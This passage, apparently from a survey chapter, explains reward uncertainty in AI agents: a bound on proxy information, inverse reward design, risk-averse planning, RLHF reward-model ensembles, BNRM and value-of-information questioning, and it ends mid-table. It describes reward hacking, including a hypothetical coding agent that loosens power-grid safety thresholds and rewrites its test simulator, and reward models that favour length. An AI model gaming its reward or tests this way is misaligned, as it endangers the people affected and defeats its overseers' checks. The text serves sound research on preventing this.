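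In *reward hacking*, an agent scores well on its proxy reward by doing something its designers did not want. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) acknowledges that most known examples are harmless but argues that the harm grows with the agent's competence. In its example, a coding agent maintains the software of an electricity grid and is rewarded for few outages and for passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a threshold. A capable agent could improve its score by loosening the thresholds and rewriting the simulator, but this would increase the risk of a catastrophic blackout. An incompetent agent would struggle to get any code change accepted.

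In their model, the agent knows its environment and picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. The true reward lies between −1 and 1 and depends only on the outcome, not on how the agent brought it about. They compare the agent with two baselines:

- $V_0$ is the best expected true reward of a policy chosen without any knowledge of the environment or the reward. A humanoid robot with random control signals falls over and lies there, which is useless but safe.
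- $\bar V$ is the best expected true reward when a capable agent maximises a reward function that carries no information about the true one. Such an agent might rearrange the world in pursuit of an arbitrary goal.

Marklund and colleagues have in mind settings where $\bar V$ is close to zero and $V_0$ is well above it. They call performance catastrophic when it falls below a threshold $V^\dagger$ between the two. Their main theorem gives the number of bits of information about the true reward $r^*$ that a proxy $\hat r$ must carry to keep a capable agent above the threshold:

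$$I(r^*;\hat r)\ \ge\ \frac{1}{p}\,D\big(V^\dagger\,\|\,\bar V+\bar\sigma/2\big),\qquad D(a\|b)=a\log_2\frac{a}{b}+(1-a)\log_2\frac{1-a}{1-b}$$

Here $\bar\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the true reward in the second baseline. Each outcome has some probability, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent would achieve it if it tried, and $p$ is the largest of these probabilities. The factor $D$ grows as safe outcomes become rarer. The factor $1/p$ appears because the agent may be unable to reach any given safe outcome, so the proxy has to encode enough of them that at least one is likely to be reachable.

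With $V^\dagger=0.5$, $\bar V+\bar\sigma/2=0.01$ and $p=10^{-6}$, the bound is 2.3 million bits, or less than 300 kilobytes, which is a small dataset. Marklund and colleagues expect far more. They suggest that specifying one outcome, meaning the full record of everything a coding agent will observe, might take terabytes, and that the proxy might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. The bound reaches that size only if safe outcomes are astronomically rare among all possible ones. That may be true of complete histories of the world, but the theorem assumes it rather than proving it.

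The theorem also assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so knowing that one outcome is bad gives no information about similar ones. A second theorem relaxes this assumption by grouping outcomes into classes that share a reward, and $p$ becomes the chance of reaching some outcome in a class. Marklund and colleagues argue that $p$ stays tiny if all the outcomes in a class tend to be attainable or unattainable together. But $p$ seems unlikely to be tiny for the hospital robot, which can nearly always end the day parked with nobody hurt. If the agent can almost surely reach even one class, $1/p$ is about 1 and the bound becomes much weaker.

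Another assumption is that the designers fix the proxy before the agent learns about its environment. Marklund and colleagues expect an agent to do better if it keeps revising the proxy during use, which a belief over rewards makes possible. They also propose limiting the agent's optimisation by penalising it for moving away from the best uninformed policies. They prove that, with this penalty, a proxy carrying very little information can still lead to better results than $V_0$, provided that some of those uninformed policies are better than others.

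### What a demonstration shows

*Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning*, which Ramachandran and Amir introduced in 2007, infers a reward from a person's actions. It assumes that the person usually picks good actions and makes costly mistakes less often than cheap ones. If $D$ is a set of observed states and actions, its likelihood under a candidate reward $R$ is

$$P(D\,|\,R)=\prod_{(s,a)\in D}\frac{e^{\eta\,Q^*_R(s,a)}}{\sum_b e^{\eta\,Q^*_R(s,b)}}$$

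where $Q^*_R(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards, if $R$ is the true reward. The number $\eta$ sets how reliably the person chooses well. At zero the choices are random, and as $\eta$ grows the person almost always picks the best action.

Suppose the robot considers two weights on near-collisions, 1 and 5, equally likely. A nurse who knows that the floor is slippery steers the robot for one slot and drives slowly. Slow driving is worth 0.6 under either weight, while fast driving is worth 0.8 if the weight is 1 and 0 if it is 5. With $\eta=5$, the nurse would drive slowly with probability 0.27 if the weight is 1 and 0.95 if it is 5, so seeing slow driving raises the probability that the weight is 5 from 0.5 to 0.78. With $\eta=1$, it rises only to 0.59. If the nurse instead drives fast on a dry floor, where fast driving is better under both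 weights, the probability falls only from 0.50 to 0.48, because a demonstration is informative only where the candidate rewards favor different actions.

Doubling every reward has the same effect on the likelihood as doubling $\eta$, so demonstrations do not determine the reward scale and $\eta$ separately. In *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020) fix the reward scale by scaling each vector of reward weights to unit length. They sample from the posterior by repeatedly proposing a small random change to the weights, solving the decision problem for the new reward, and accepting or rejecting the change according to its probability. Solving the problem again for each proposal makes the method slow for complex tasks.

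An accurate model of the person matters more than the calculation. Suppose the nurse drove slowly because that corridor had a speed limit, which the robot's designers had left out of the model. Ten such trips would still raise the probability of a weight of 5 above 99.999%. More trips would not correct the error, because the robot would misinterpret each one in the same way.

### A written reward as evidence

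*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) applies the same idea to a reward written by a designer. Designers usually test a reward in a training environment and keep it if the agent behaves well there. The written reward is therefore good evidence about which behaviour they want in that environment, but weak evidence about anything else.

The method assumes that the reward of a trajectory is a weighted sum of features, such as deliveries and near-collisions, with weight vector $w$. The inference has four steps.

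1. *Simulate the proxy.* The agent works out how it would behave in the training environment $\tilde M$ if it optimised the designer's proxy weights $\tilde w$. It records the average total of each feature, $\tilde\phi$.
2. *Model the designer.* If the true weights are $w^*$, the designer is more likely to choose a proxy whose behaviour in training is good by those weights: $P(\tilde w\,|\,w^*,\tilde M)\propto\exp(\eta\,w^{*\top}\tilde\phi)$. Here $\eta$ measures the designer's skill.
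3. *Invert the choice.* Bayes' rule gives the posterior over the true weights:

$$P(w^*=w\,|\,\tilde w,\tilde M)\ \propto\ \frac{\exp(\eta\,w^\top\tilde\phi)}{Z(w)}\,P(w)$$

4. *Plan with the posterior.* In a new environment, the agent chooses a plan that does acceptably well under the weights it still considers plausible.

The term $Z(w)$ sums the same exponential over every proxy the designer could have written. It prevents the agent from favouring weights that would give all behaviour a high reward. It also takes the most computation, since each possible proxy has its own planning problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate it either by sampling some proxies or by treating the written reward as $\eta$ demonstrations of the behaviour it produces in training.

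Suppose the hospital robot's designers tested a weight of 5 on a dry floor. Fast driving is better there for any weight below 20, so the test implies only that the intended weight is probably below 20. On a slippery floor, slow driving is better for any weight above 2, so testing the same weight there would imply that the intended weight is probably above 2. If the only candidates are 1 and 5, choosing 5 for the slippery building is exactly as informative as the nurse's slow trip, and the probability that the intended weight is 5 again rises to 0.78.

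Suppose the robot moves to a ward where oxygen hoses lie across the floor. The designers never thought of hoses, so the proxy doesn't penalize driving over them, and a robot that takes the proxy literally will do so. The training building had no hoses, so the total for that feature is zero under every proxy. The feature's weight therefore drops out of both $\exp(\eta\,w^\top\tilde\phi)$ and $Z(w)$, and its posterior is the same as its prior. This leaves the robot very uncertain about how bad it is to drive over a hose, as it should be.

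#### Lavaland

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on a grid called Lavaland, where an agent should reach a target quickly, stay off grass and avoid lava. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test map was 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. The researchers measured how often the agent entered a lava cell.

In two simpler versions, the agent's features identified the terrain directly. One version introduced lava as a new terrain that the proxy did not penalise. The other imitated reward hacking with two sensors that always agreed in training. In the test, one sensor read lava as grass and the other read it as the target. The proxy could have relied on either sensor, so the posterior gave both possibilities similar weight, and the cautious agent headed for a target on which both sensors agreed. In both versions, the cautious agent entered lava less often than an agent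 that took the proxy literally.

The harder versions had no lava feature. Each terrain type produced its own pattern of 50 noisy measurements, and the designer's proxy gave 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. When the researchers fitted this proxy directly to the measurements by linear regression on 1,000 examples, the results resembled those of the simple versions. When they first trained a classifier to label each cell as dirt, grass or target, every method did much worse. The classifier could label a lava cell as the target, and the agent then had to infer its uncertainty from labels that had lost the relevant information.

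No human designers took part in these experiments. The researchers drew the proxy at random in the simpler versions and chose it by hand in the harder ones. Real designers may make systematic errors, such as forgetting the same hazard in every test, and the agent's simple model of the designer does not account for these. The method also fails if no reward in its hypothesis space resembles the true one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of terrain described by its colour values, where a weighted sum of red, green and blue is unlikely to match what anyone wants.

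### Acting on a belief about the reward

An agent could maximise its expected reward under the posterior. Because the expected return of a plan is linear in the reward weights, this is the same as planning with the average weights. A hose that might be harmless or disastrous is then treated the same as one known to be mildly bad. The spread of the posterior has no effect on the plan unless the agent can learn more about the reward before it acts.

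Hadfield-Menell and colleagues drew samples from the posterior over reward functions and chose the plan with the best reward under the worst sample. Taking the worst sample separately at each time step avoided lava more reliably than taking one worst sample for the whole trajectory, though it is more pessimistic. When the choice is made at each step, a sample only has to penalize one type of terrain heavily to protect the agent from it, whereas a single sample for the whole trajectory has to have the right reward for every terrain.

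Worst-case planning also needs a reference point. If the robot scores staying parked as zero under every sample, it will leave only if the trip scores above zero in all of them, so one sample in which hoses are very dangerous can keep it parked for ever. In Lavaland, the best reference point was the average behaviour in the training environment, which made the agent prefer plans that resembled what the designer had approved. This probably worked because the test maps were similar to the training map. Even then, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit, the agent avoids unfamiliar things that are good, such as a pot of gold, as well as lava.

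#### Between the mean and the worst case

Brown and colleagues propose an objective that lets the designer choose how much caution to apply. Their method, Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning (BROIL), looks for the policy that solves

$$\max_\pi\ \ \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_R\big[\psi(\pi,R)\big]+(1-\lambda)\,\text{CVaR}_\alpha\big[\psi(\pi,R)\big]$$

Here $\psi(\pi,R)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ if the true reward is $R$. At $\lambda=1$ the agent plans for the mean reward, and at $\lambda=0$ it considers only the worst fraction $\alpha$ of its belief.

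The robot's two routes show how $\lambda$ affects its choice. Suppose the 5% chance of losing 100 on the fast route now represents a belief that the intended reward heavily penalises something along that route. The fast route has a mean of 4.5 and a CVaR of −45 at the 10% level, while the slow route always returns 4. The robot takes the fast route only if $\lambda$ is above 0.99. If the possible loss on the fast route were 10 instead of 100, the mean would be 9 and the CVaR zero, and the robot would take it for any $\lambda$ above 0.44.

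For small problems with known dynamics, BROIL is a linear programme, because CVaR equals the maximum of $t-\frac{1}{\alpha}\mathbb{E}[\max(0,\,t-\psi)]$ over all real $t$. With the rewards already sampled, Brown and colleagues found the best policy for a grid of 3,600 cells in about two minutes on a laptop.

Instead of the agent's return alone, $\psi$ can be the agent's return minus the demonstrator's, so that a reward counts as bad only if the agent does worse than the demonstrator under it. Brown and colleagues compared the two choices on a grid of white and red cells, after a single demonstration that stayed on white. An agent that planned for the mean reward took a shortcut through the red cells. With $\lambda=0$, the agent that used plain return still crossed one red cell, because white cells might also carry a penalty and a longer path crosses more of them. The agent that used the difference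 in returns avoided red cells entirely.

Both versions clearly outperformed two earlier methods, one that ignored risk and one that planned for the worst case. The earlier methods tried to match how often the demonstrator visited each kind of cell, which made their policies so random that they sometimes moved away from the exit. But Brown and colleagues scored every method across the posterior that BROIL optimised for, so the comparison does not show how the policies would perform if that posterior were wrong.

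#### Tests against a known reward

*Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Javed, Brown and colleagues, 2021) extended BROIL to continuous movements and unknown dynamics. After each batch of trial runs, the algorithm scores every run under all the sampled rewards, which takes more computation but no additional trials. It then finds the rewards under which the current policy does worst and gives extra weight to improving the policy under those.

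In one task, a robot had to collect rubbish and stay out of a grey border after seeing only three pairs of demonstrations, each marked with which of the two was preferred. In another, a robot arm had to reach a target near a region that no demonstration in its five pairs had entered. The table gives averages per test episode.

| Method | Rubbish collected | Steps in grey border | Steps in unknown region | Steps at target |
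|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the preferred demonstrations | 3.4 | 2.7 | 11.3 | 39.9 |
| Plan for the most likely reward | 2.6 | 1.2 | 28.4 | 16.8 |
| Plan for the mean reward | 1.6 | 1.2 | 13.5 | 94.5 |
| BROIL | 8.4 | 0.1 | 1.7 | 102.0 |

The rubbish task shows how a mean reward can be misleading. The preferred demonstrations included both more rubbish collection and more time on white ground, so the mean reward gave the two roughly equal weight. An agent could therefore score well by staying on white ground. Many of the sampled rewards penalised white ground, so BROIL could do well under all of them only by collecting rubbish. In this task, caution improved performance on the intended goal without losing reward.

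In the arm task, the unknown region had a positive weight on average only because the demonstrations left its weight undetermined. BROIL avoided the region, which counted as a success in the experiment but would have been a failure if the region had been valuable.

Javed and colleagues reported results on the rubbish task for the best setting of $\lambda$, which was 0.8. In the video game Boxing, where BROIL scored 23.9 and no other method scored above 1.7, the best setting was 0.3. A designer who does not know the true reward cannot find the best setting by comparing scores. Values near zero also made training unstable. In a navigation task, the policy trained with $\lambda=0$ had worse average return and CVaR than the one trained with $\lambda=0.2$.

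### Reward models for language models

Developers of language models face the same problem on a larger scale. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and a neural network called a reward model learns to give the preferred response a higher score. The usual likelihood says that people prefer response $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability $1/(1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)})$. This is the formula for a demonstrator with two options and $\eta=1$. Training then adjusts the language model to maximise

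$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $x$ is the prompt and $y$ the response. The second term penalises the language model $\pi$ for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model before this training. The best policy gives each response a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. The penalty limits optimisation in much the same way as the one that Marklund and colleagues analyse.

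A standard reward model outputs a single score with no measure of its uncertainty. A common remedy is to train several reward models separately, as an *ensemble*, and measure uncertainty by how much their scores disagree. Coste and colleagues (2024) tested three ways of combining the scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) shows that one formula produces all three.

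#### Deriving the pessimistic reward

Let $p(r)$ be the belief about the reward of a particular response. An adversary may replace it with another distribution $Q$, at a cost of $\beta$ times the divergence of $Q$ from $p$. The effective reward is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

$$\tilde r=\min_Q\Big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[r]+\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(Q\,\|\,p)\Big\}$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $Q$ to zero, while requiring that $Q$ sum to one, gives $Q^*(r)=p(r)\,e^{-r/\beta}/C$, with $C=\mathbb{E}_p[e^{-r/\beta}]$. The adversary shifts probability towards low rewards. The divergence is then $-\mathbb{E}_{Q^*}[r]/\beta-\log C$. When this goes back into the formula, the two terms in $\mathbb{E}_{Q^*}[r]$ cancel and leave

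$$\tilde r=-\beta\log\mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big]$$

The three rules follow from this expression. For large $\beta$, it expands as

$$\tilde r=\mu-\frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}+\frac{\kappa_3}{6\beta^2}-\cdots$$

where $\mu$ is the mean, $\sigma^2$ the variance and $\kappa_3$ a measure of asymmetry. As $\beta$ goes to infinity, only the mean remains. Stopping after the second term gives the variance penalty, which is exact if the belief is a normal distribution. For an ensemble of $K$ models with scores $R_i$ and a lowest score of $R_{\min}$, the formula becomes

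$$\tilde r=R_{\min}-\beta\log\Big(\frac1K\sum_i e^{-(R_i-R_{\min})/\beta}\Big)$$

As $\beta$ goes to zero, the logarithm approaches a constant, so the second term vanishes and the minimum remains.

Take ten reward models, eight of which score a response at 1 and two at −1. The mean is 0.6. With $\beta=0.5$, the effective reward is

$$-0.5\,\log\big(0.8\,e^{-2}+0.2\,e^{2}\big)=-0.5\,\log 1.586\approx-0.23$$

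The adversary has raised the probability of the low score from 20% to 93%. Other values of $\beta$ give different results:

| $\beta$ | Mean | Effective reward | Mean minus $\sigma^2/2\beta$ | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.54 | −1 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.18 | 0.28 | −1 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | −0.23 | −0.04 | −1 |
| 0.1 | 0.60 | −0.84 | −2.60 | −1 |

The variance penalty approximates the exact formula well at high $\beta$ but poorly at low $\beta$, where the penalized score falls far below the lowest score any model gave. Hahami and colleagues still recommend it as a default for small ensembles. The exact formula is sensitive to a single low score, and a small ensemble has too few models to estimate the shape of the distribution. Even the variance estimate has a relative error of about 71% with five models.

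The method uses the same $\beta$ for the adversary and for the penalty on moving away from the reference model. This leaves developers with one fewer parameter to tune, and it makes the reward more pessimistic when the language model has more freedom to move. However, the two coefficients serve different purposes, and Hahami and colleagues note that the coefficients need not be equal.

#### A Bayesian derivation that rewards uncertainty

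The same paper gives a second derivation that doesn't involve an adversary. It shifts rewards so that the highest is zero, then assumes that "this response is optimal" is a yes-or-no event with probability $e^{r/\beta}$ when the reward is $r$. Averaging over the belief and applying Bayes' rule gives $\tilde r=\beta\log\mathbb{E}_p[e^{r/\beta}]$, which is at least as high as the mean. In the example with ten models and $\beta=0.5$, it is 0.89.

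If the reference model produces the disputed response as often as another response that all ten models score at 0.6, then after training on the pessimistic reward, the language model would produce the disputed response about a fifth as often as the other. After training on the optimistic reward, it would produce the disputed response 1.8 times as often. The caution in the first formula therefore comes from the adversary, which the designers have to add because Bayes' rule alone does not make an agent cautious about its reward.

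### Errors that every model shares

The main objection to ensembles is that their members can all be wrong in the same way. Hahami and colleagues cite Eisenstein and colleagues (2024), who found that ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it. If all ten models score a bad response at 1, the variance is zero, so the effective reward is 1 for every value of $\beta$, and taking the minimum score also gives 1.

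Ensemble members are likely to share errors because they usually learn from the same comparisons. If the people who made those comparisons tended to prefer longer answers, every member can learn to reward length. The belief about hoses was wide because the prior covered many possible weights and the training building ruled none of them out. An ensemble has no such prior over rewards, and its members may extrapolate to unfamiliar responses in similar ways. Eisenstein and colleagues also found that taking the minimum can do worse than taking the mean when the ensemble is small or its members are too similar.

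Some systems measure the reward model's uncertainty by disagreement within an ensemble, and send uncertain comparisons to a stronger language model. This helps when the ensemble's members disagree, but if they all make the same error, the system doesn't send the comparison.

#### Changing the reward model itself

Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, tried to stop a single model from learning such biases. Their model, BNRM, describes each response by a list of non-negative factors $\theta$, most of them close to zero. A second list $\Phi$ gives each factor's weight, which is the same for all responses, and the reward is the weighted sum $\theta^\top\Phi$. Both lists have probability distributions, with priors that favour values near zero. The model is intended to give misleading factors, such as length, almost no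 weight.

The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each reward model judged correctly. All the models were based on Gemma 2B, a small language model, and trained on 40,000 comparisons. The first column uses held-out data from the same source, and the others use different benchmarks. InfoRM is an earlier method that limits how much information about a response can reach its score.

| Reward model | Same source | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench | RewardBench |
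|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 | 64.5 |
| Ensemble | 69.9 | 72.2 | 71.1 | 65.2 |
| InfoRM | 71.6 | 83.9 | 71.4 | 71.2 |
| BNRM | 74.2 | 83.6 | 75.2 | 72.5 |

The ensemble improved on the standard model by only one or two points, while BNRM improved on it by five to thirteen. BNRM also needs only one model. With an eight-billion-parameter language model, it added 1.3% to the training time.

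It is less clear that the gains come from the Bayesian treatment of uncertainty. Training balances accuracy on the comparisons against a penalty for departing from the priors. In the standard Bayesian formula, the penalty on each response's factors has a weight of 1, but Duan and colleagues got the best results with a weight of 0.00001. The priors therefore had much less influence than they would under Bayes' rule. The restriction to non-negative factors may explain much of the improvement.

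Duan and colleagues tested what happens when a language model optimises against the reward score, which accuracy on fixed comparisons does not show. They generated several responses, kept the one with the highest reward, and judged it with a separate "gold" reward that stood in for human opinion. As selection became stronger, the standard reward model's choices showed reward hacking, while BNRM's stayed in line with the gold reward.

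BNRM was also used to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open language model. GPT-4.1, acting as judge, rated the trained model's answers better than the original's in 50% of cases and worse in 22%, with ties in the rest. Two human experts who compared 50 pairs of answers preferred the trained model in 51% of cases and the original in 31%. These comparisons show that training with BNRM improved the answers, but not that BNRM works better than a standard reward model, because the trained model was compared with the original rather than with one trained using a standard reward model. Results on standard benchmarks were mixed. The score for following instructions rose from 72.8% to 78.2%, while the score on a test of everyday reasoning fell from 77.2% to 74.7%.

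The most direct test of a shared bias used pairs in which the worse response was deliberately longer and better formatted. The correlation between a response's length and its reward fell from 0.488 for the standard model to 0.123 for BNRM. But accuracy on these pairs rose only from 33.6% to 36.3%, so BNRM still scored the worse response higher in almost two-thirds of them.

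## When human help is worth its cost

A person who read those pairs of answers could have told BNRM that the longer ones were worse. But people have little time for such questions, and an agent that asks about everything leaves the work to its users. The agent therefore has to weigh how useful an answer would be against the time and effort needed to give it.

### What an answer is worth

Suppose an action gains 10 with probability 0.9 and loses 50 otherwise, while doing nothing gains nothing. Acting gains $0.9\times10-0.1\times50=4$ on average, so an agent with nobody to ask should act. If the agent can first ask someone who knows the outcome, it acts only when the action will gain 10, and averages $0.9\times10=9$. The answer is worth the difference, 5, so the agent should ask if the penalty for asking is less than that.

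The same comparison works for any question. Let $U(a,\theta)$ be the value of action $a$ when the unknown quantity is $\theta$, and let $y$ be the answer. The *value of information* is

$$\text{VOI}=\mathbb{E}_y\Big[\max_a\mathbb{E}\big[U(a,\theta)\,|\,y\big]\Big]-\max_a\mathbb{E}\big[U(a,\theta)\big]$$

In the first term, the agent chooses its action after hearing the answer, and in the second it chooses without one. The agent should ask only when the VOI exceeds the cost of asking. The hospital robot's braking test similarly used one slot to gain information.

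People make mistakes, which lowers the value of their answers. Suppose the person is right 80% of the time, whether the action is good or bad. The person correctly says "good" with probability 0.72 and wrongly says it with probability 0.02, so acting on that answer contributes $7.2-1=6.2$. When the person says "bad", the action is still good with probability 0.69. This is below the break-even point of 0.83, so the agent does nothing and its average stays at 6.2. The answer is therefore worth 2.2. For a person who is right with probability $q$, the value is $14q-9$. Below about 64% accuracy, the value is zero because the agent would act whatever the person said.

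Before subtracting the cost of asking, an answer never has negative value for an agent that knows how reliable the person is, because the agent can ignore it. (The off-switch game, a model of when a robot would let people switch it off, also relies on the information in a person's choice.) But an agent that overrates the person can lose by asking. If it fully trusted someone who was right 60% of the time, it would average 3.4, less than the 4 it would earn without help.

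The value of asking a human also depends on the agent's risk criterion. An agent that maximises CVaR at the 10% level would assign no value to even a perfect answer, just as it would never run the braking test.

Valuing questions one at a time can also mislead. Suppose two advisers are each right 60% of the time and err independently. Neither answer alone can change the agent's choice. If both advisers say "bad", however, the agent does better to do nothing, so the pair of answers is worth 0.36. An agent that values each question separately would never consult the first adviser. In *Active Reinforcement Learning*, Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020) studied an agent that incurs a query cost each time it observes its reward. They note that the long-term value of this information is intractable to compute even for bandits, so practical methods must approximate it.

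### Choosing questions about the reward

An agent that is unsure of its reward also has to decide what to ask. In Inverse Reward Design, a written reward shows which behaviour the designer likes best in the training environment, but not how she ranks the alternatives. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) addresses this limitation.

In their example, Alice is setting up an agent to buy plane tickets. She would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid an overnight flight. She adjusts the reward until the agent picks the best available flight, a $7 nonstop, and doesn't notice that she forgot to penalise overnight flights. The agent later buys an overnight flight.

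Active Inverse Reward Design would have asked Alice to choose between two reward functions that both ignore layovers. One leads the agent to a $6 flight and the other to an $8 daytime flight. Both flights are worse than the $7 one, but by choosing the reward that leads to the $8 flight, Alice reveals that she would pay more to avoid overnight travel. The agent then updates its belief with the likelihood from Inverse Reward Design. This update takes much less computation than before, because the normalising sum covers only the rewards in the query.

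The agent picks the query with the highest *expected information gain*:

$$I=H[\text{answer}]-\mathbb{E}_{r}\big[H[\text{answer}\,|\,r]\big]$$

Here $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, and $r$ is the true reward. The first term measures how unpredictable the answer is, and the second subtracts the part that comes from human error. For the risky action, an answer from the person who is right 80% of the time has an entropy of 0.83 bits, but 0.72 of those are noise, so it carries only 0.10 bits of information. A perfect answer has an entropy of 0.47 bits, all of it information. Without the second term, the agent would prefer to ask the less reliable person.

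#### What the tests found

Mindermann and colleagues tested the method on a flight-choosing task with 20 features and on a grid where an agent had to approach hot objects and avoid cold ones. They gave the agent 20 queries and measured its regret in environments it had not seen. A formula simulated the designer's answers, and the agent used the same formula to interpret them. The results therefore show how well the queries can work when the agent's model of the person is correct.

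Queries that offered the designer every possible reward did best at first. Small queries did better after about five rounds, once the agent knew the best training behaviour and needed to learn about the other behaviours. Choosing queries by information gain worked much better than choosing them at random, and the advantage grew as uncertainty fell. Building a query by repeatedly adding the reward that most increased information gain worked as well as searching 10,000 random queries.

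Mindermann and colleagues also tested queries in which the designer sets the weight of a single feature while the others stay fixed. These were informative even when the true reward contained hundreds of feature interactions that the queries could not express. But when the agent wrongly assumed there were no such interactions, it became nearly certain of its belief and still performed badly in new environments, because information gain measures only how much the agent narrows down the hypotheses it considers.

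Queries about the training environment can't reveal the weight of a feature that is absent from it, such as the hoses on the hospital ward. *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) therefore collects environments that the agent meets in use and queries a person about them in batches. Until the answers arrive, the agent plans cautiously, either for the worst sampled reward or with a penalty on variance. The person has to answer each query separately for every environment in the batch, so ten queries on a batch of ten environments require a hundred answers.

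### Certainty and better decisions

An answer can remove a lot of uncertainty without helping the agent. Suppose the hospital robot assigns equal probability to 1 and 5 as the intended weight on near-collisions. A reliable answer removes one bit of uncertainty whether the floor is dry or slippery. On a dry floor, the robot should drive fast under either weight, so the answer doesn't increase its reward. On a slippery floor, the robot would drive slowly without the answer and earn 0.6 per slot. With the answer, it could drive fast in half the cases and earn 0.7 on average. The answer therefore adds an average of 0.1 for each remaining slot. If asking reduces the total reward by 0.6, the amount earned in one slow slot, then asking is worthwhile when more than six slots remain.

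The risky action also shows that an answer's value doesn't depend only on how uncertain the agent is. A perfect answer is worth 5 whether the action is good with probability 0.9 or 0.5, although the agent is more than twice as uncertain about the action in the second case. The answer is worth most, 8.3, at the break-even probability of 0.83, where the agent is least sure what to do. An agent that asked wherever its uncertainty was greatest would therefore use the person's time on less valuable questions.

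Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) show in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* that expected information gain equals the value of information for an agent whose reward is the logarithm of the probability it assigns to the truth. This makes it the right measure for an agent that gains only by becoming more certain.

Judging questions by their information gain makes it hard to account for the cost of asking. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) uses a stopping rule that weighs a question's information gain against its cost, and with simulated users the rule stopped close to the best point. But the gain is in bits and the cost is in human effort, so someone has to decide how much effort a bit is worth. If questions are judged by their value of information instead, the gain and the cost are both in units of reward.

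#### Tests with people

*Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* (Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh, 2023) compared the two triggers by having 22 people supervise a simulated car on a crowded motorway. The car had learned in advance how valuable each action was under many driving preferences, and it kept a belief about which preferences its user had. At each step, it calculated the value of asking the user to choose between two actions, such as slowing down or overtaking. It asked the best question if its value was above a threshold. The comparison methods asked either at random or whenever the value of the best action was uncertain.

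| Trigger for asking | Questions | Repeated questions | Deviation from preferred speed | "Asked at important points" (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of information | 8.2 | 0.0 | 7.9% | 5.3 |
| Uncertainty | 10.3 | 8.5 | 14.7% | 4.0 |
| Random | 8.8 | 1.0 | 11.3% | 4.2 |

Most of the uncertainty trigger's questions repeated the previous question, probably because the user's answer had not removed the uncertainty that prompted it. A value-based trigger avoids this problem because a question has no value if its answer would change nothing. However, users rated the value-based trigger significantly better than the uncertainty trigger on only one of five ratings, the one in the table.

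Information gain can still work well if designers direct it at what matters. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) considers a robot arm that learned from demonstrations in which the teacher neglected some goals, such as keeping a coffee mug away from people. The researchers make the robot's prior flat on the neglected features, so the most informative questions are about those features. The robot also tells the user which feature it is unsure about. In a study with 12 people and ten questions per task, both changes improved the learned reward, and the explanations made the questions easier to answer. The researchers told the robot which feature had been neglected, so the study did not test whether it could identify that feature itself.

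In their simulations, when there was one neglected feature and the questions were explained, performance peaked after a few answers and then fell as the robot received more. The simulated users attended only to the neglected feature, so the robot grew more certain of that feature's weight but learned nothing about how to balance it against the others.

### Asking, acting or waiting for a correction

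Language-model assistants face the same choice whenever a request is ambiguous. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built a system called REVOIR that estimates the value of asking while the conversation is under way, without any extra training. In its version for answering questions, it works as follows:

1. *List possible intents.* A language model proposes five things the user might mean and scores how well each fits the conversation. The normalised scores serve as the belief.
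2. *Simulate the answers.* The model drafts five clarifying questions. For each question and each possible intent, it imagines the user's answer, updates the belief, writes the response it would then give and estimates how good that response would be.
3. *Compare the values.* The value of asking, $V^{\text{ask}}$, is the average quality of those later responses minus the cost of the question and its answer. The value of acting, $V^{\text{act}}$, is the expected quality of responding now. The assistant asks only if $V^{\text{ask}}>V^{\text{act}}$.

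When the user can correct a poor response, $V^{\text{act}}$ also includes the value of trying again, minus the cost of the correction. This can make acting better than asking. Suppose the assistant gives one interpretation a probability of 0.7 and another 0.3, a right response is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, and a question or a correction costs $c$. Without a second chance, acting is worth 0.7 and asking is worth $1-c$, so the assistant should ask whenever $c$ is below 0.3. If the user can correct the response, acting is worth $1-0.3c$, which is better than asking for any $c>0$ because the user has to step in only 30% of the time instead of every time.

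This assumes that a wrong first attempt does no harm. If it adds a loss of $L$, asking becomes worthwhile once $L$ exceeds about $2.3c$. An assistant should therefore ask before deleting files, but it can answer a question about a film without asking and let the user correct any misreading.

#### Results on ambiguous questions

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested this on ambiguous factual questions. The table shows results for a small model, Llama-3.1-8B. Neither REVOIR nor a version that maximised information gain penalised messages up to 300 words for the user to read and 150 to write. Under the entropy rule, the model asked questions until the belief was concentrated enough. With plain reasoning, the model decided for itself.

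| Method | Questions, no correction possible | Correctness | Questions plus corrections, when possible | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVOIR | 5.2 | 0.550 | 3.6 | 0.569 |
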